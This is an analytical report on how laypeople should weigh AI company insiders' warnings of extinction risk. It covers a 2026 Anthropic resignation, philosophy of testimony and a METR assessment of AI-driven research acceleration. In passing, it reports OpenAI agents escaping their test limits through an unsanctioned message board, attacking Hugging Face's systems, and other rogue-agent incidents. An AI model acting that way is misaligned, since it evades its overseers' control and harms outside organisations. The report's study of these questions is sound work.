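# Expertise and self-interest in AI insiders' risk testimony

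## What AI insiders have said and why their word is disputed

Some current and former executives, researchers and other staff at companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence systems say publicly that those systems could cause a catastrophe, and several of them mean human extinction. These insiders know things that outsiders do not, because they work with AI models before anyone else can use them. They also have money, careers and political aims that a warning can help or hurt. People in the field have argued for years about how far to believe them, and in September 2026 the argument reached a mass audience.

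### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at Anthropic's rival OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. He said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives who try to sound sensible in the press express fear in private. The Next Web, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they are under, rather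 than fake.

This resignation differed from earlier ones of its kind because serving colleagues agreed with him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably do what their makers intend), wrote within a day that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He estimated the chance at above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He also rated the risk from present models as low, which PinkNews reported in *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) but much of the other coverage left out. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

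*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was then weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios) reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or deliberate "fear marketing". Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Any such marketing failed with her, since she also said she would plead with investors to keep their money out of a company with such values.

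Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually argues for beating China to advanced AI, called the risks frightening. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay asking for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him.

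President Trump answered on Monday 14 September. In posts that ABC News carried in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Trump meant this as a comment on their business sense. Someone else could use the same question to argue that the executives are sincere, since people seldom lobby for rules that could bankrupt them, or that they expect the rules to bankrupt somebody else.

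Trump's adviser David Sacks had already spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September uproar was a coordinated "psyop" timed for the election season, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying that someone had prepared the groundwork for "this psy op" long before and that Coxon's thread only set it off. Musk runs an AI company himself and has put the chance of human extinction as high as 20%, so he was objecting to the campaign rather than denying the danger.

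### Earlier warnings and the numbers attached to them

More senior people had already said most of what Coxon said. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts his post as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was "in peril". In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. They did so after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

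Leike's post drew about 6 million views, Sharma's about 1 million and Coxon's more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributed the difference largely to timing, since the American public had turned against data centers that spring. He also cited what economists call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible as people hear it repeatedly. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against what Coxon said.

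Several insiders have attached a probability to their warning:

- **May 2023.** Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a 10–20% chance that AI takes over with many or most humans dead, as Bove (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*. He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.
- **After May 2023.** Hinton, since leaving Google, has given a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction.
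- **17 September 2025.** Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". He was answering a question about the probability that AI destroys humanity, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).
- **July 2026.** Musk gave a 10–20% chance of extinction, in NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*. In an earlier interview with Cruz, which The Spectator quoted in *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*, he had said 20%, "maybe 10 percent", within five to ten years.
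- **September 2026.** Hubinger gave a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade.

These figures refer to different outcomes and different periods, so it would be a mistake to average them or read a trend into them. "Really, really badly" could include many outcomes less severe than extinction, and some of the estimates have no end date.

Other senior figures have avoided giving a number and described the risk as above zero, which could mean odds of one in a billion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a "non-zero chance" that AI kills everyone, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that the odds were "not zero".

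### Meaning it and being right

Unlike those who call the warnings marketing, some critics accept that the insiders are honest but think they are wrong. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside the companies at the center of the dispute, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that Coxon was acting in good faith. He thought the publicity was coordinated in the ordinary way, with an exclusive for a newspaper and probably a request to sympathetic groups to share the thread. But he described people at the leading companies, Anthropic above all, as working with "a religious energy" that distorts their sense of where the technology is going. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes seriously AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He also concedes that many of these researchers bet on AI's progress early and have been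 right "again and again".

The computer scientist Cal Newport was much angrier in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, but he too doubted the insiders' judgement more than their sincerity. He does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He guesses that a Silicon Valley faith in technological salvation drives both the insiders' work on AI and their fear of it.

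A listener therefore has two doubts to settle, and evidence that settles one may not settle the other. Proof that Hubinger lies awake at night would rule out the marketing theory in his case, but it would not answer Lambert's objection.

### Testimony, credence and conflict of interest

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes are about to fail. His statement is testimony, which means he offers it as a reason to believe what it says. She cannot inspect the brakes herself, so she has to decide how much to trust him. Her credence is how strongly she believes that the brakes are about to fail, expressed as a probability. It may have been 5% when she drove in and 70% after he spoke. The mechanic also has a conflict of interest, which is a stake that gives someone a reason to say something whether or not it is true. He earns money by fitting new brakes. He might have told her the same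 thing even if her brakes were fine, so she learns less from his statement, though his stake does not make the brakes safe.

The insiders' warnings are testimony, and Hubinger's "above 10%" is a personal estimate of a risk that no one has measured. Conflicts of interest are common on both sides of the dispute. Jensen Huang, who agreed with Trump by speakerphone on 14 September that the alarm was excessive, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on. Share prices slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out.

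One short statement can also contain very different kinds of claims. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, that models from several developers had recently hacked their way into real companies, and that the catastrophe could come in the next few years. He is a very good witness to what his colleagues believe. The hacking is publicly documented. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced such break-ins over the summer. The last claim is a forecast. Marks has seen more of the technology than his readers have, and much of the disagreement is about how well that helps him predict the future.

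### Four kinds of witness

Executives have the widest view of any insiders because they can see every team's results, security incidents before they become public, the company's accounts, and plans for future models. On 8 September, OpenAI chose to tell reporters that it had started training a much more powerful model on 28 August, which is how outsiders learned of it. An executive who warns of catastrophe may gain investors, a reputation for candor, or influence over regulation. The same warning can also scare investors away and anger a president. Executives must also follow securities law, which requires a company about to list its shares to disclose the risks it faces.

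**Current staff** see less of the company but more of the technology. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the large AI companies work with models weeks before the public gets them, and with early training data on future models months ahead. Staff also hear what their colleagues say in private. They can lose their jobs by speaking, and most of what they own may be company shares. Safety researchers have a further stake, because their teams matter more if the danger is real. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. He may well mean it, but the offer can't be tested. According to Slashdot's summary of a CNN report, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), staff also fear they will soon lose their bargaining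 power to AI that can do their work, which gives them a reason to speak now.

**Former staff** can talk without an employer's permission, but their inside knowledge ends the day they leave. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI. A former employee may gain an audience or a second career in policy work, and may hold a grudge. People who leave an AI company without safety concerns have little reason to announce it, so the public mostly hears from those who leave alarmed.

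**Outside reviewers given access** see some of what insiders see. They include government testers, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute, and independent researchers whom a company lets in to examine a model or an incident. They don't depend on the company for a salary, but they see only what it agrees to show them. In the same week as Coxon's resignation, Gaydio relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the Institute before release. Reviewers also have a reason to be tactful if they want to be let in again, and a reason to report hazards if finding them is their job. Amodei has proposed placing independent watchdogs inside the companies, and Altman and Musk have agreed.

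### The question

Someone reading Hubinger's post already assigns some probability, perhaps 1% or perhaps 30%, to the kind of AI catastrophe he describes. How much should a warning like his change that probability?

A reader can make progress on how much the insiders' testimony should change her mind without knowing whether they are right. She could trust Hubinger's honesty completely and still hardly change her mind, if she thinks that working at Anthropic doesn't make anyone better at predicting the next decade. A reader who suspects some salesmanship might still change her mind a good deal, if she thinks that a company with nothing to fear would have picked a different slogan.

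Five answers recur in the dispute, and more than one of them may be true, since they need not apply to the same speakers:

- Insiders deserve heavy weight, because they see evidence that nobody else can see.
- Their warnings advertise the product, because a machine that could end the world sounds like a powerful one.
- The warnings serve large firms by inviting rules that smaller rivals could not afford to meet.
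- Insiders understate the danger, because speaking plainly can cost them money, work and friends.
- Listeners should set testimony aside as far as they can and rely on evidence that outsiders can check.

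## How a layperson can judge an expert

David Hume wrote *Of Miracles*, the tenth section of his 1748 *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, to discredit reports of people rising from the dead, but he began with ordinary witnesses. He argued that nothing about testimony guarantees its truth. People believe one another because experience has taught them that most people remember events fairly well, prefer to tell the truth, and feel ashamed when caught lying. How much they believe a witness should therefore depend on their experience of that kind of witness. They are right to be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have a stake in what they say, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently.

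A personal stake is only one item on that list, and a listener has to weigh it against the others. Hume also described a witness nobody would need to doubt, with enough sense and learning to avoid deluding himself, a reputation for honesty to lose, and a story about events so public that any falsehood would be exposed. Senior AI researchers do have reputations to lose, but much of what they report happens inside companies, where a falsehood could go undetected for years.

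What the witness reports also matters. The stranger the event, the stronger the testimony has to be, and a listener should ask whether it is more likely that the speaker would "deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly from his experience, even though his conclusion was wrong. A rule that measures reports against past experience will do worst with new kinds of events, and an AI catastrophe would be one of those. Hume did separate frost, which was merely unlike anything the prince had seen, from a miracle, which contradicts everything anyone has seen. Extinction caused by AI is more like the frost, because no law of nature rules it out. It therefore calls for strong testimony, but much less strong than a resurrection would.

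### Trust by default

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, instead based trust on an inborn human tendency to accept what others say. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he compared believing what people tell us to perceiving things through the senses. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* explains that children accept everything they are told and adults learn when to withhold belief.

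C. A. J. Coady, a modern defender of testimony, pointed out that no one has checked much of it. In a passage from his 1992 book that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, he wrote that we have not inspected the geography of the world or a fair sample of the laws of the land, or made the observations behind our belief that the lights in the sky are immensely distant bodies. If people had to confirm first-hand that testimony is generally reliable before trusting any of it, they would be entitled to believe very little.

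Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees with Coady that nobody can verify testimony in general from scratch, but she argues that a listener only needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker about a particular statement, which the listener can often get. On her account, a trustworthy speaker is both sincere and competent on the subject, meaning that whatever he sincerely says about it will be true. A listener may presume sincerity as long as she stays alert for signs of its absence. She may presume competence only on subjects that people nearly always get right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On harder subjects, such as the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, she needs to know something specific about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

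The two sides disagree less once a listener knows that the speaker has a motive to mislead. Those who favor default trust say that contrary reasons can override it, so the dispute becomes which reasons count. Fricker distinguishes facts that are strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from facts that merely cancel the listener's right to assume he is trustworthy. Owning company shares is a fact of the second kind, so the listener needs to look further before she relies on a researcher who owns them.

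Alvin Goldman pointed out in *Experts* (2001) that default trust also fails when two speakers contradict each other. A listener may have an initial right to believe Hubinger, who fears extinction, and an equal right to believe Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who thinks the alarm is excessive, but she can't believe both. Whichever theory of testimony she prefers, she needs evidence about the two men.

### Lying and believing what suits one

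Fricker's two parts of trustworthiness can fail separately, and a conflict of interest can damage either. It can lead an expert to say something they don't believe (insincerity) or to believe something because it suits them (motivated belief). Goldman also separates the two, writing that interests can distort even an expert's sincerely stated opinions.

Reid remarked that everyone knows the difference between a lie and an error of judgement. He also distinguished giving testimony, as a witness does in court, from expressing a judgement, as the judge does. His sense of "testimony" is narrower than this report's. By his standard, Marks is a witness when he reports what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger is closer to a judge when he estimates the chance of extinction.

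To check for insincerity, a layperson can compare what a speaker says in public with what he says in private and what he does. Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private is evidence of this kind, if he is right. She can also ask what the speaker would lose if somebody exposed him. These checks don't detect motivated belief, because a researcher who has talked himself into a convenient opinion will also express it in private and act on it.

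A layperson can check for motivated belief by asking whether the expert held the view before he had a stake in it, whether people with the same evidence and no stake reach the same conclusion, and whether he changes his estimate when one of his predictions fails. Motivated belief can also lead an expert to underestimate risk, since an engineer who loves his job has a reason to think it harmless.

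Hume noticed that a religious enthusiast may imagine he sees what isn't there, or may knowingly tell a false story with good intentions, because it serves a holy cause. An insider who sincerely fears extinction could likewise knowingly exaggerate how alarming a test result was. So a listener who is convinced that the insider's fear is sincere should still check the test result.

Watching an expert's face probably won't help a layperson judge whether he is sincere. Fricker held that insincerity often shows in a speaker's manner, because few people are expert at hiding it. Michaelian (2010) replied in *In defence of gullibility* that, given research on how well people detect lies, monitoring a speaker is about as reliable as trusting him blindly. This is a reason not to judge Coxon or Altman by how they come across in an interview. The objection is weaker when a layperson relies on what she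 knows about a speaker's pay, audience and earlier statements, because she doesn't have to read his face to use that information.

### Why people cannot check everything themselves

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that nobody, not even an expert, can check everything for themselves, so a layperson who studied AI to form her own view would still have to rely on others. His example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. One group spent another 60 person-years analyzing about a third of the data. The work yielded 47 events to measure. No one could have done the experiment alone, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

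According to Hardwig, a layperson can have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. If she insists on thinking everything through for herself, her beliefs will be cruder and less reliable than if she had deferred. Hardwig denied that such second-hand reasons are evidence for the claim itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that people depend on experts but argues that these reasons are evidence for the claim. The disagreement makes little difference to someone deciding how much to change her credence, because either way the expert's opinion gives her a reason to change it.

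In Hardwig's case for deference, an expert is someone who has carried out a long and systematic inquiry. He argues that an expert's opinion is better than a layperson's when such inquiry is both necessary to answer the question and capable of answering it. Coxon's years of work on pretraining taught him how companies make models more capable, but critics like Lambert and Newport doubt that any amount of such work can show how likely human extinction is or when it might come.

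Hardwig also allowed that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake that would damage his standing, is covering for colleagues, or is giving in to pressure from his field. He thought that attacks on the speaker, which philosophers usually treat as a fallacy, are more useful to laypeople than to experts, because an expert can test a biased colleague's argument directly, whereas a layperson has to accept or reject it without testing it.

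When experts disagree and a layperson can't rank them, according to Hardwig, the layperson can only suspend belief or settle on a belief without a rational basis for it.

### Goldman's five tests

Goldman was more hopeful. He asked what evidence a novice could use to favor one of two people who both claim expertise but contradict each other. He listed their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, other experts' appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

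Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice can't check. But the novice can still follow how two speakers respond to each other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, polished answers are poor evidence of knowledge, because debaters and coached witnesses practise giving them.

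*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) offers a test for someone with a high-school education and access to the web, which is to check whether a person answers objections or only repeats the claim. Suppose a man says that no fossils exist of animals in transition between species. A paleontologist describes a line of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the man repeats his claim. An onlooker who knows nothing about fossils can see that he hasn't answered the paleontologist.

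A reader can apply this test to AI insiders when the argument is public. For instance, she could check whether any of them has replied to Newport's claim that agents built on language models cannot become superintelligent on their own. She can't apply the test when an insider's case rests on an unreleased model, because his critics haven't seen the model either and have nothing to rebut.

Counting the people who agree with an expert can mislead a layperson, as Goldman shows. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, ten thousand of them agreeing with him adds no evidence beyond his own word.

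Suppose 500 drivers take their cars to a mechanic, and 100 of the cars have failing brakes. He warns 80 of those 100 drivers, but he also wrongly warns 80 of the 400 whose brakes are fine. Half of the 160 drivers he warns have failing brakes, so a driver who gets a warning should raise her estimate of the chance that her brakes are failing from 20% to 50%. She then asks for a second opinion.

| Who gives the second opinion | Agrees, of 80 correct warnings | Agrees, of 80 false alarms | Chance of bad brakes if he agrees |
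|---|---|---|---|
| An apprentice who always agrees with his boss | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| An apprentice who agrees three times in four, whatever the state of the brakes | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| An equally good mechanic elsewhere, who inspects the car himself | 64 | 16 | 80% |

The agreement of the apprentice who sometimes dissents is worth as little as that of the one who never does, even though he looks more independent. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The driver needs someone who is more likely to agree with the first mechanic when that mechanic is right than when he is wrong. (In Goldman's terms, the second opinion must have a likelihood ratio above one, given the first.) Witnesses are independent in the relevant sense to the extent that they meet this condition.

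A second expert can meet the condition by gathering his own evidence, or by carefully checking the first expert's reasons for flaws and being willing to object if he finds any. Because experts differ so much in this respect, a small group of careful and independent ones can outweigh a larger group that follows its leaders. Goldman would not side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

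In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic in the table is correct, but it assumes that the driver already knows how good the first mechanic is, and usually she doesn't. If the apprentice could choose among garages and picked this one for its results, his loyalty is some evidence of his boss's skill.

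A reader can apply only part of this test to AI insiders. She can count the 1,300 employees who asked in July for help in pacing AI development, but she can't see how each of them reached that view. Colleagues hear about the same experiments and read the same internal arguments, and some may have joined their company because they already agreed with it. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than one person's judgment, but weaker than 1,300 independent judgments. Agreement from people outside the companies would add more if they had examined the evidence themselves.

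Anderson advises laypeople to accept a conclusion once the vast majority of trustworthy experts, using different methods and kinds of evidence, have converged on it, and to suspend judgement until then. Suspending judgement is difficult for a reader who has to put some probability on catastrophe, but that reader can stay fairly close to their initial estimate.

**Appraisals by other experts.** Goldman treats degrees, posts and prizes as a form of agreement, since the people who award them are certifying that someone has mastered methods they share. Anderson ranks testifiers from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and then leaders in the relevant field, and she thinks the weight given to their testimony should rise steeply with rank. Hinton, who has a Nobel Prize, and Christiano, who led a research team at OpenAI, are easy to place near the top of their field.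 But that field is how to build and study AI systems, and no comparable body tests whether people can foresee a catastrophe.

Goldman says that if only one of two speakers has a reason to lie, that speaker's credibility suffers badly. He cites research on new cancer drugs to show that interests matter in practice. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap could arise without anyone lying, for example if companies choose which drugs to study or researchers give their sponsor the benefit of the doubt.

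Goldman worried more about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete for money may habitually overstate their findings to outsiders. Their agreement with one another is then weaker evidence than it seems, and a novice can hardly detect the problem. Anderson also counts conflicts of interest against a speaker's honesty, along with faked data, cherry-picked figures and repeated misrepresentation of opponents, so a reader can look for those as well.

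A reader can often find out what interests an AI insider has, because shares, jobs and policy aims are often public. It is harder to tell which way those interests might bias the insider's testimony. Because people on both sides of the dispute have stakes in it, a reader who applies this test will seldom find a disinterested expert.

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence available to a novice. Even if she doesn't know the subject, she can often check the expert's answers by waiting. Predicting whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 takes an astronomer, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts after a repair. Luck is a poor explanation when someone repeatedly picks the right answer out of thousands of possible ones. An expert with a proven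 record can then vouch for others, including the people he trained.

A reader can check the experts' shorter-range predictions, about what models would be able to do and by when, against what happened. Nobody could do the same for a forecast of extinction, because no one would be alive to check it. Even Lambert grants that many of them have a good record on AI's progress, but that doesn't mean they are right about catastrophe.

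Anderson adds a requirement missing from Goldman's list, which she calls epistemic responsibility. Experts should answer to other experts by sharing their data and methods, submitting their work for review, and making their case to colleagues before taking it to the press. Insiders who announce a danger on X do poorly by this standard, and so do companies that keep their test results to themselves. Anderson objects only to withholding data without good reason, and preventing misuse may be a good reason. Even then, the reader can't rely on other experts to have checked the results.

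### When outsiders have no test

Laypeople can judge an expert best when some of his successes are visible to people who lack his skill. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks what happens when they are not. You can test someone who claims to be good at throwing axes by watching him throw one at a target. You can also judge aeronautical engineers over time, because planes rarely crash. But most people can't tell a good proof in number theory from gibberish or judge a result in particle physics.

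Laypeople have some reason to trust particle physics because nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test that outsiders can interpret and no link to a field that has one. His likeliest examples are moral and artistic judgement. He calls a field a cognitive swamp if tests and links exist but are hard to interpret, and he suggests that high finance was something like one before the mortgage crash.

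Anyone can judge Anthropic's engineering by trying Claude, but Claude's quality is very little evidence for forecasts about extinction by the people who built it, such as Hubinger's 10%. A working reactor is evidence for particle physics because it would fail if the physics were wrong. By contrast, a company could build an excellent model even if its staff were completely wrong about extinction.

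Outsiders do seem to have some evidence for judging who can forecast an AI catastrophe, though. An insider who predicted that models would break out of their test environments, as OpenAI's did before July 2026, was right about something outsiders can check, and that success is more relevant to the danger than a good product is.

Nguyen's deeper worry is that a layperson with no outside test of expertise must rely on her existing judgement to choose experts. If that judgement is poor, she will choose badly, and the experts she chooses will make it worse. He calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. A reader who starts out thinking catastrophe is 30% likely may be impressed by how well informed Hubinger is, while one who starts at 1% may find Newport sensible. If each then reads the people their favorite recommends, their views could be further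 apart in a year.

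## The case for giving insiders' warnings heavy weight

A driver listens to her mechanic mainly because he has had the car up on a lift. Once she tells him everything she has noticed about the brakes, he has all of her evidence as well as what he learned from looking at the pads. If he is honest and reasons about brakes at least as well as she does, she has no good reason to prefer her own estimate to his.

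One can argue for trusting AI insiders in the same way. People who work at Anthropic or OpenAI have access to everything the public can read about AI, but they also see unreleased models, failed tests, security incidents and the pace of internal research, often months before anyone else. If this evidence were reassuring, we would expect it to calm them, but many of them are frightened. Marks says that concern rises with seniority, and senior staff generally see more. Outsiders can therefore learn something about the hidden evidence from how insiders react to it.

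This argument assumes that insiders are honest and reason well, which Lambert doubts. It also assumes that the hidden evidence bears on the claim they are making, since evidence about one question gives them no advantage on an unrelated one.

### What insiders know

An insider may have technical skill, private information about AI systems, or knowledge of how the company behaves. Few people have all three.

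Technical skill is the ability to build and study AI models. Many people outside the companies have it, so it gives no reason to trust an insider over a skilled outsider. Insiders keep this skill when they leave, so Coxon still knew how to train a model after he resigned.

Private information means facts that an insider can observe and the public cannot, such as how an unreleased model performed in a test. It becomes outdated quickly because companies keep replacing their models.

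Knowledge of how the company behaves includes whether a launch date moved when a test went badly, or who overruled whom. It takes no technical skill, and a company lawyer may have more of it than a star researcher. Coxon drew on it when he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he had been there only four months. Hubinger also drew on it when he said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. It is hard to think of anyone better placed to know, since he leads the research that would produce such a plan.

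OpenAI's incidents show that staff can learn of AI misbehavior before the public does. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Staff may not have noticed every case immediately, so the time between an incident and its publication is the longest they could have known about it before the public. But when outsiders doubted in June that agents would do such things, some OpenAI employees may already have had unpublished evidence that they did.

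The attack on Hugging Face in July is the best-known incident. According to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a House of Commons committee chair to Britain's AI minister, several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. The models were unreleased, so nobody outside OpenAI could have tested them beforehand.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

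METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what access adds. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence, whether released or not. It assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears on warnings from Coxon, Christiano and Amodei about AI that accelerates its own development.

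Between 12 August and 29 October, METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use, and training compute (the computing power used to build a model). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the materials it saw, which also includes Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

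METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, roughly those with clear answers, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and it was unsure how well progress on these tasks carries over to messier work.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives METR's figures:

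| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The main estimate means that one year brought about as much progress as two years at the earlier rate, whereas a figure of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. METR suggested two possible reasons why the figure across all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

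METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life".

Access to internal models visibly changed the result. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, observes that someone looking only at released models can argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That reading no longer fits once the internal models are included. He also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People inside the companies, by contrast, were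 already saying that things were moving fast.

So insiders reported something, well-informed outsiders doubted it, and outsiders who then gained access came to agree with the insiders. The argument for trusting insiders needs cases like this, but this is only one, and it concerns the speed of research rather than the danger. The same organisation, METR, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

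### Checking what staff say about their own work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what METR's finding implies about Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency gained from researchers' ideas. Suppose the two used to contribute equally to growth. If total growth doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, the researchers' contribution must grow three times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

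Finding such ideas takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally, so if only labor increases, it has to grow by the square of the improvement she wants to explain, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her final estimate is roughly 10 times.

Anthropic staff say informally that internal models multiply their work by about 12. On its own, that figure would deserve little weight. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey about model use, partly because it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from such surveys. Cotra's calculation closely matches the staff's figure, which gives an outsider some reason to take them more seriously. But she calls her own figure very uncertain, so the match may be partly luck.

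### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

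Readers know roughly what information they are missing because Bot Mutiny lists it, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't examine the analysis behind that finding or METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

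Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about what it meant. An outsider can't tell how much the hidden evidence should add to her confidence.

Someone who accepts METR's estimate is trusting METR instead of Anthropic. That is probably an improvement, since METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models for the work. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. Midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter, Anthropic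 dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

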